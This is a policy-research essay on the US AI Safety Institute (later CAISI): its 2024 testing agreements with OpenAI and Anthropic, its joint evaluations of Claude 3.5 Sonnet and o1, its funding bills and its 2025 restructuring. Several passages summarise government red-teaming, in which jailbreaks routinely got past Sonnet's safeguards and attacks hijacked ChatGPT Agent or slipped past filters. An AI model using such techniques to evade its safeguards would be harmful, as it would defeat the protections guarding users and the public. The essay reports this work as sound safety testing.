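On the day of the agreements, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California's legislature could vote that week on SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Fortune (2024), the bill would have been the first US law to require companies that build large-scale models to test them for safety.

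OpenAI had opposed the bill eight days earlier in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). It said that federal agencies, including the US AI Safety Institute, were best placed to manage CBRN risks, and that if states competed with them for experts, this would dilute scarce expertise. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. That is roughly true of the letter, which is mostly about who should regulate and the risk that companies would leave California.

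A company making this argument benefits if a federal institute is already testing its models. OpenAI's preference for national rules is well documented, and Altman's emphasis on the "national level" a week later is consistent with it. I infer that OpenAI signed the memorandum partly to strengthen its case against state rules, and I think the inference is strong if the company's later conduct reflects its motives at the time. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited its commitment to work with CAISI in a letter urging California to avoid duplicate requirements. In a post about the letter, OpenAI also asked that companies be able to follow federal and global safety guidelines instead of separate state rules.

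But the bill cannot have been the only reason. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September 2024, and OpenAI still gave the institute access to o1 before releasing the model in December.

The explanation that developers wanted federal testing as a substitute for state law fits Anthropic poorly. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain of this.

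#### Expertise on weapons and hacking

Anthropic's own explanation, that it wanted expert testing, is more convincing. It had let the British institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the British institute had shared its results with the American one. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) also noted that Anthropic was already sharing some of its models with Britain. The American agreement therefore extended something Anthropic was already doing, and was probably a small burden.

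In testimony to a congressional committee, Clark (2025) discussed the memorandum under the heading "National Security Testing". Anthropic (2025) told Congress that the agreement had enabled research on how to evaluate capabilities relevant to national security. OpenAI gave a similar reason in September 2025, when it said that working with governments let it "tap into their national security expertise". Both companies are therefore on record as wanting this expertise, but only Anthropic put it first in August 2024. The later statements are weaker evidence of the original motive, because by then both companies knew how useful the testing had been and the Trump administration had given the institute a narrower focus on national security. In its 2024 announcement, NIST had referred more broadly to "a range of risk areas".

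### The first joint tests

The American and British institutes published two joint evaluations in 2024. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the second was of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. In both cases the institutes gave the developer their findings before the release. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after.

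The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. Some tests were question-and-answer exercises, which another model usually graded. In others the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a task and tools, ran each proposed action on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first tried their whole setup on practice tasks to find faults, such as a confusing prompt, that might make a model look less capable than it was.

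The American institute's hacking test used 40 challenges from public competitions, each requiring the solver to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The British institute's test used 47, including 32 private ones, which lowers the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The British institute called a challenge "apprentice level" if it needed the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience. For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on earlier models from both companies, and the o1 evaluation also included the upgraded Sonnet.

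| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They show the share of tasks solved, except in the machine-learning row, where 100% is the largest improvement that humans had achieved. Neither model appeared much more capable than those already available to the public. The clearest gain was on the public hacking challenges, where o1 solved every problem that any comparison model solved, plus three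 cryptography problems that none of them solved.

NIST warns that the smaller differences may fall within the margin of error, so they should be read cautiously. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges in its own evaluation and 46% when it served as a comparison for o1. The o1 evaluation had only 13 such challenges, so ten percentage points amount to little more than one challenge. The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives two different scores for o1 on these challenges, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results, and NIST's page gives the lower one.

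The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. With bioinformatics software, however, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 also improved with such tools. A test of the model alone would not have shown this. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models.

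The American testers tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests that it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers also used private jailbreaks and could routinely get around the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. The release was less reckless because other companies' models had the same weakness and the upgraded Sonnet's dangerous capabilities were mostly close to those of models already on the market.

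The institutes were frank about how little they could conclude. Both evaluations say access lasted a "limited period", but the institutes did not publish its length. OpenAI gave them an early version of o1 that lacked some of its final safeguards, which is probably why the evaluation did not cover them. This version also had trouble using tools. Staff adapted their software to get around this, but the British testers still said they could not estimate the ceiling of the model's abilities. Most of the British hacking tasks were at the two easiest levels, and none were at the level of a government's hackers. The institutes also spent much less on running the models than hiring a person for the same tasks would have cost, so a determined attacker with a bigger budget might have got more out of the models.

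In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release", and the o1 report carries the same warning. The institutes thus expressly declined to give the government stamp of approval that Schwartz had imagined. Both companies still mentioned the tests in their own documents. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the joint testing as part of its effort to work with outside experts. OpenAI's safety document for o1 reports that the institutes evaluated a version of the model but leaves out the results.

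The o1 evaluation is also some evidence that the government had expertise to offer. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests and reviewed transcripts of the model's attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

### What the companies reported in September 2025

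On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the two institutes. The work had changed considerably since 2024, when the institutes mostly measured what a model could do. The accounts mostly describe testers looking for weaknesses and developers fixing them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch but did this testing on the released version. That is a good argument for the part of the 2024 agreements that covers access after release, which gets less attention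 than pre-deployment evaluation.

The British institute had meanwhile been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met about once a week as OpenAI made changes and the institute retested the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger.

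Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process. The testers attacked the filters that Anthropic uses to catch dangerous requests and answers, before and after release, and found several ways past them. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching that one fault.

Both companies gave the testers far more than the 2024 announcement required, including unfinished safeguards and versions of their models without the usual protections. Anthropic also gave the testers live scores from its filters, and OpenAI let British testers read the written reasoning of the models that monitor its systems. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this kind can be more valuable than a single evaluation before launch.

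These are the companies' own accounts, and neither gives an example of advice that the company rejected, but the government bodies endorsed them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both firms provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". The reported fixes are also specific enough that there is little reason to doubt they happened.

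If the accounts are broadly right, the agreements had become something a company might want for commercial reasons. Skilled government teams were finding faults in its products, apparently without charge, and the company kept control over what it released. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, though it doesn't establish why they signed in 2024, when nobody could know how well the agreements would work. Anthropic encouraged other developers to join.

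### Developers without an agreement

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only companies with announced agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had none until May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta did not sign on either occasion.

None of the four seems to have explained why it didn't sign an agreement in 2024, so their reasons are guesswork. Google DeepMind's absence is the most puzzling, because it had been giving models to the British institute before OpenAI or Anthropic did and evidently had no objection in principle to government testing. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its main products, so it may have thought OpenAI's agreement already covered the models that mattered. The US institute could test many of Meta's models after release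 without asking Meta, because they were free to download. There is even less evidence about xAI's reasons.

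## The campaign to give the US institute a legal basis and a budget

No statute set out the American institute's tasks when it signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and a new president could have closed it by order. Most of the leading American developers asked Congress that year to establish the institute in law. Congress had not done so by December 2026, although few people in the debate opposed the idea itself.

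### The two letters of 2024

The campaign was run by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technologies. They sent their first letter on 29 July 2024 to the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for the institute. It had more than 45 signatories, including companies, universities and campaign groups, according to Gastfriend (2024) in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. The second letter went to the leaders of both chambers on 21 October. The coalition had over 60 members, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

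The lists of names at the end of the letters show which developers signed:

| Developer | July 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Google | Did not sign | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Anthropic's absence in July probably doesn't indicate opposition, since it signed its own agreement with the institute a month later. Google's position is less clear because it had no such agreement until 2026, but by October it also backed the institute publicly. Meta signed both letters but joined neither the 2024 nor the 2026 testing agreements, so a company could evidently support giving the institute a legal basis without committing to provide it with models.

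The July letter was mainly about helping businesses adopt AI. ITI and ARI (2024) and their co-signatories argued that many firms were holding back because they worried about the risks, and that voluntary standards from the institute would reassure them. They expected companies outside the technology industry to benefit most, because those companies could not develop their own ways of assessing AI systems. They compared the standards with NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary tool that some businesses had used to win customers' trust. They also warned that without such an institute the United States could lose its lead over other countries in setting standards.

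The signatories stressed that NIST "does not possess regulatory authority" and presented this as a strength, because companies could help write standards they would be able to follow. They wrote that American innovators were the best people to say which guidelines would be "necessary, practical, and beneficial". This is a fairly open request for influence over the standards, though it is reasonable up to a point, because developers know things about their models that officials don't.

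The July letter mentions guidelines on evaluating capabilities but does not ask for the institute to test models before their release. In the October letter, ITI and ARI (2024) and the other signatories did ask for this, calling for an institute "focused on research and development and pre-deployment testing and evaluation". The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed between the two letters, may explain the change, because by October the signatories could describe such tests as work already under way.

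The October signatories asked Congress to act before its term ended in early January. They said other countries were founding their own institutes and might "write the rules for this powerful technology" if Congress did not act. The presidential election was two weeks away, so they may also have wanted a statute in place before a new administration could close the institute, though they did not give this as a reason in the letter.

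The July signatories asked for "appropriate authorization" and the October signatories for "necessary resources", but neither letter named a sum of money. Neither asked for mandatory submission of models, a power to block releases, or preemption of state laws. The letters also didn't ask for the institute's work to be limited to national security. The October letter refers to the "resilience and safety of AI systems", which is broad enough to cover the risk of a model resisting correction.

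The signatures are good evidence that these companies supported establishing an institute in law, but weaker evidence of how much they cared. Adding a company's name to a list of 60 takes almost no effort. The July letter doesn't name a bill, although the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* presented it as urging passage of one. A signatory could still have lobbied against particular clauses.

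Others had asked for money more directly. In January 2024 four senators, including the majority leader Chuck Schumer, requested $10 million to set up the institute, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). In April the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and four other organisations, including the software trade association BSA, led more than 80 signatories in asking Congress to meet NIST's full budget request for AI.

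### The bills of 2024

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have formally authorized the institute within NIST to develop guidelines, tests and standards with companies and federal agencies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. According to Tech Policy Press, it was meant to establish a center that would keep the United States ahead in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems.

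These are purposes for a research and standards body. Neither bill would have required a developer to submit a model for testing or pass a test. The bills would have written into law an office that an administration had created, which is what the signatories of the letters wanted.

Both bills had sponsors from both parties and got through committee. The House Science Committee approved its bill on 11 September 2024, along with eight other AI bills. Axios (2024) took the day's votes as a signal that lawmakers wanted to act that year. But the Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting either bill, so both lapsed.

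The July letter had gone to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, who favours light regulation of AI. People who share that view have a serious reason to object even to an institute that only writes voluntary standards, because companies can end up having to follow them. A court may use the standards to decide whether a company was careless, or a state may copy them into law. Large developers with staff to spare for NIST's working groups would then have helped write rules that their smaller rivals must follow.

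The signatories partly answered this objection by arguing that a statutory institute would give companies of all sizes a voice in the standards. They could also have said that states were already writing AI laws without waiting for federal standards, as California's legislature did when it passed its safety bill a month after the first letter. The objection is therefore a better reason to watch who writes the standards than to have no institute.

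### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte tried again in the next Congress, introducing the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. It is evidently a revision of his 2024 bill, because it amends the same law and its main section has the same heading, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability". But its statement of purpose no longer includes the words "robustness, resilience, and safety". The center would instead measure risks, including those to national and economic security. It would be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

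Testing would remain voluntary under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as it stood before the committee amended it. The center's director would set up a process for developers to enter "voluntary agreements", and the center could then run classified and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The director would have 180 days to define which systems count as frontier systems. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. A separate clause denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

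Developers would gain more from the confidentiality clause. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had given it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. If a developer told the center that its own filters failed against a certain kind of attack, for example, a state regulator could not use the disclosure to order a repair. The clause might also have limited what the Commerce Department could rely on when it blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, depending on how a court interpreted "regulate".

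There is a reasonable case for this protection, since a company is likely to be more candid with testers if its admissions can't be used in enforcement against it. But the government could learn of a serious fault and be unable to act on that information. It is also unclear whether the clause covers the center's own test results, which depend on a model the developer supplied but were not themselves "provided" by the developer. Regulators and companies would probably disagree about this if an enforcement action relied on those results.

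The bill would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy that it convened, and would let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The Mythos episode showed that the center can test a model and still have little part in the decision about it. Including the director in the meetings would make the test results harder to overlook, though it would not give the director a vote.

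This bill would also codify the center only temporarily, because the section creating it would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

#### The $20 million ceiling

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Transformer explains that a procedural rule stops a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. The figure is therefore the most the rules allowed, and nobody seems to have calculated it from the center's needs.

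When the House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities but admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress.

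The White House apparently had no objection in principle to a larger budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources. He did not have to find the money himself, but his statement suggests that the size of the budget was not a partisan matter.

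The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. According to the House Science Committee, members also added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development". The second addition would have the center follow progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of more capable successors. This would extend the center's work somewhat beyond weapons and hacking.

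#### The study of moving CAISI

The bill also provides for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce Department agency or become a separate agency within the department. The study would consider what further authority and money the center needs. But under the bill the commerce secretary "may" conduct the study and doesn't have to, so a secretary who preferred the present arrangement could choose not to.

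Some lawmakers have considered a bigger move, to the Energy, State or War Department. According to Transformer, the reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a tester's interest in safety. The Energy Department has experience with national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But the 2024 signatories valued NIST in large part for its reputation as a neutral standards body, and a company might be less open with a department that builds weapons. The study in the bill would not cover these departments.

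### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte had a more ambitious plan for the center. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would authorize $300 million for CAISI over fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and let it pay technical experts above the usual government limits. The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

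CAISI's most important new task would be to license and oversee the private auditors that the draft would require developers to hire. This comes closer to regulation than anything in the other three bills, because CAISI would decide who qualified as an auditor and could act against careless ones. Its influence over a release would still be indirect, since developers could reject an auditor's recommendations.

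Licensing also has the familiar weakness that the developer would presumably pay the auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. For the license to mean much, the center would need enough staff to check a sample of audits itself. That need makes the $100 million a year look less extravagant than it does next to the center's current budget.

The draft met opposition mainly because of preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving in place state rules on how people use AI. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) urged Congress to reject the draft, but it counted stronger federal standards-setting among the draft's "worthwhile provisions" and said Congress could pass such provisions on their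 own merits. Some Republicans objected instead that regulation could undermine innovation.

The groups' argument is hard to rebut in CAISI's case. The center doesn't need preemption to test models, and the unanimous committee vote later that month shows that a separate bill could win support from both parties. Supporters of the draft could reply that federal standards achieve less if a developer must also satisfy several different state laws. That may be a reason for preemption, but not for delaying the center until preemption passes.

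The sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills. The AI Security and Innovation Act included the part on CAISI, but not the $100 million or the licensing, and the FRONTIER Act contained the safety rules. By 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. If he did, a vote for the center might again be a vote for preemption.

The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Democrats who disliked the preemption clause now had good reason to wait. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER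 Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Any bill that failed to pass by 3 January would have to start again, as the 2024 bills did.

The developers' role is much less clear than in 2024, when they signed the letters. OpenAI had asked for more money and support for the center by August 2026, but that did not amount to endorsing either bill. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported transparency and third-party audits. He named no company, and his remark concerned the safety rules more than the center's budget. The 2024 signatories did not necessarily all support the 2026 bills, because much of what the bills contain was not in the letters.

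### What the money would buy

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer. Its appropriation provided $10 million. The other $5 million came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Repaying the loan may be a burden later. At the June committee meeting, Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, offered and then withdrew an amendment on reimbursing loans, which suggests that at least one member was worried about repayment.

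The appropriation does not guarantee CAISI $10 million. The statement that accompanied it, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, reserves "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI money for CAISI.

| Source or proposal | Amount per year | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $5 million | Two-year loan |
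| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Through House committee, not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft, since divided up |

According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If CAISI receives $15 million, the British budget would be a little under $90 million. UK AISI would then have up to twice as much money per employee, which could pay for higher salaries, more computing power or outside research. Funding CAISI at $100 million a year would give it slightly more than UK AISI, while $20 million would be less than a quarter of the British budget.

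As a rough estimate, if one technical specialist costs $400,000 a year, including salary, equipment and overheads, raising the budget from $15 million to $20 million would pay for about 12 more specialists, and raising it to $100 million would pay for just over 200. The real numbers would be lower, because testing also requires computing power and secure premises. If the $20 million had to replace both the loan and the appropriation, the center would gain only $5 million.

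The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. The center would have to recruit everyone else on ordinary government terms, in competition with companies that pay far more. The cap is tolerable with a budget of $20 million, but it would make little sense with $100 million. At the same meeting, Obernolte also offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the cap.

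Estimating how many evaluations the money would buy is harder. Multiple-choice questions cost little to rerun on each new model, but testing whether an agent can break into a realistic network requires people to build the network, find faults in the setup and read through the agent's attempts. The low-budget tests of 2024 did not show how much a better-funded attacker could achieve, so the center might do better to spend extra money on longer and harder tests than on more tests.

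Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". This seems right. The main benefit of the smaller bill would probably be stability, which might help the center attract specialists.

Congress would still have to appropriate money for whatever it authorized. At the start of December the government was running on a temporary funding measure due to expire on the 11th, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). In April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had published a letter asking House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's draft, lists $1.1 billion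 for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. NIST's total the year before was $1.85 billion, although the two totals may not cover the same items.

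## How developers responded to the 2025 cuts and renaming of the US institute

No statute protected the American institute when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, because the 2024 bills had lapsed that month. By June, its founding order had been revoked, its director had left and it had been renamed. Developers spoke up for it less during these months than they had the previous autumn, but the two that had testing agreements with it kept those agreements.

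### From January to June 2025

Trump repealed Biden's AI order in his first days in office, fulfilling a campaign promise, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The repeal did not close the institute. On 23 January Trump signed his own order calling for an AI Action Plan, and in February the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. The consultation closed on 15 March with 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to*. The government had said it wanted to sustain American dominance in AI and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so respondents had good reason to frame their requests in those terms.

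Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February. Later that month the press reported that layoffs were coming at NIST, especially among probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss. The institute was barely a year old, so presumably many of its employees were on probation. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 20 February that deep cuts to the institute would not fit well with the stated views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

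It is hard to tell how many of the reported cuts took place. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) put the number of probationary staff affected across NIST at 73. On 11 March, two days before agencies had to submit their reorganisation plans, the House Science Committee Democrats (2025) were still writing about cuts they feared. By 17 March, according to Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025), mass firings had hit both NIST and the institute hard. But on 20 March the Oregon congressional delegation (2025) referred to reports of "ongoing and planned layoffs" at NIST, and on 1 April Tech Brew (2025) still described the gutting of the institute as something officials were reportedly preparing. NIST clearly lost staff, and the institute probably did too. However, the institute kept enough people to continue testing models,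 so the worst reports did not come true.

Wired reported in March that the institute's outside research partners had also received a revised cooperation agreement, which no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and included an instruction to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". This agreement covered joint research and was separate from the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

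Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". This describes the institute poorly, because its tests were voluntary. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's order, which imposed reporting duties on developers, but Trump had already repealed it.

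The center's tasks changed less than Lutnick's rhetoric implied. They still included voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of their models and security guidelines. The main changes were a narrower range of risks and more work on foreign systems.

### What each developer wrote in March

The institute's future was still undecided when the developers sent in their submissions, which gave them an obvious opportunity to influence it. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that Michael Kratsios, the nominee to run the White House science office, had told senators that he would "assess the AISI" and help find the best path for it.

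Anthropic (2025) made the plainest request, asking the administration in its submission of 6 March to "Preserve the AI Safety Institute" within the Commerce Department and to build on the agreements the institute had signed with developers. Its case rested entirely on national security. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development, and Anthropic said voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed its own findings. It also wanted NIST to design tests with the military and the intelligence agencies, and government testers to have classified computing facilities. Platformer compared this approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic was raising AI risks in language the administration would accept.

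Anthropic also went further than OpenAI or Google on mandatory testing, writing that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. It wanted the government to be able to produce the evidence it would need to decide on a testing law, but was not yet asking for such a law. Even an opponent of regulation could accept this reason for keeping the institute, since the evidence might show that no law is necessary.

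In a submission dated 13 March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted the government to test models on secure federal premises, coordinate technical standards for evaluating them, compare American models with foreign ones and share classified intelligence about threats. The word "perhaps" suggests that OpenAI cared more about these functions than about the institute, and would have accepted a different office.

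Google did not name the institute in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, but said the government's ability to evaluate frontier models was "particularly valuable" where it has unique expertise, as it does on CBRN and cyber threats. Google suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks", develop safety benchmarks and help build a market of private evaluators. The institute was already doing some of this work, which could have continued under Google's proposal even if the institute had closed.

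Google also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. An American testing body would then be worth more to Google, because one evaluation could open several markets. The British institute, however, would have much less to do with American models. (Google later moved some way in the other direction, when it promised the British institute priority access in the memorandum of December 2025.)

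There is less evidence about Microsoft and Meta. *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (Axios, 2025) relied on a summary of Microsoft's filing. The summary included support for NIST, but it does not establish whether Microsoft mentioned the institute. Meta gave its submission to Platformer, which reports that most of it defends open models, which anyone can download, and that the word "safety" never appears. If so, Meta did not refer to the AI Safety Institute by name. This count may be wrong, because the same article undercounts the word in OpenAI's submission.

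Both companies also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported nonprofit whose other members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its submission, the forum supported national security testing and asked the government to coordinate more closely with foreign testing bodies such as UK AISI. A joint statement is good evidence only of what all six companies could tolerate. Still, a gap in Meta's or Microsoft's own filing does not mean the company opposed government testing.

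| Developer | Position on the institute in March 2025 | Operative phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep it and build on its agreements | "Preserve the AI Safety Institute" |
| OpenAI | Reshape it, or perhaps use another office | "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" |
| Google | Did not name it, but wanted NIST to lead evaluations | "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks" |
| Microsoft | Supported NIST, position on the institute unclear | None available |
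| Meta | Apparently did not name it | None available |

In their proposals on testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not suggest a budget for the institute or repeat the 2024 request for a statute. This may be because they were commenting on a White House plan and the White House cannot pass a statute, though OpenAI and Google used the same consultation to ask for preemption, which also needs Congress.

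### Reactions to the layoffs and the new name

Trade bodies objected to the layoffs more directly. On 10 March, the Software & Information Industry Association and seven other groups, including TechNet and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sent Lutnick a joint letter (SIIA 2025). According to Axios, the groups warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would affect the American AI industry's ability to lead, and they proposed a "reshaped approach" tied to security and economic goals. FedScoop reports that they credited the Commerce Department's "light-touch, non-regulatory approach" with continued American innovation, so like the signatories of July 2024, they were defending NIST partly because it does not regulate.

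The joint warning was mainly about NIST. ARI had written separately the week before to support the institute by name. Another signatory, the Center for Data Innovation, told the White House in its own submission to preserve the institute but refocus it on foundational standards, according to TechTarget.

No frontier developer signed the joint letter under its own name, although six had signed the letter to Congress in October 2024. The organisers may not have invited companies, since all eight signatories were associations, think tanks or advocacy groups. The clearest public response to the threatened cuts from a developer is Anthropic's request to preserve the institute, made four days before the joint letter.

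ARI was optimistic about the new name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" and credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. That description is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's remarks about censorship, but it fits the list of tasks fairly well.

The developers' later statements are more about the center's work than its name. When the administration published the Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed its emphasis on "strengthening safety testing" and said that many of the recommendations reflected its March submission. The accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in September show that both were willing to work with the renamed body, but they don't show what either company thought of Lutnick's reasons for renaming it.

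### OpenAI's offer of testing in return for relief from state law

Lehane wanted the partnership to give AI companies "a single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. Without it, a developer might have to deal separately with the Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, each of which could want its own tests. Under his proposal, one office would bring in expertise from across the government. Companies could take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and the government would learn about their models' risks and capabilities.

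In return, the government would share classified intelligence with participating companies, protect the information they handed over and make it easier for them to win public contracts. It would also provide "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. Preemption would require an act of Congress, as acknowledged in a footnote, so the Commerce Department could not have completed the deal by itself.

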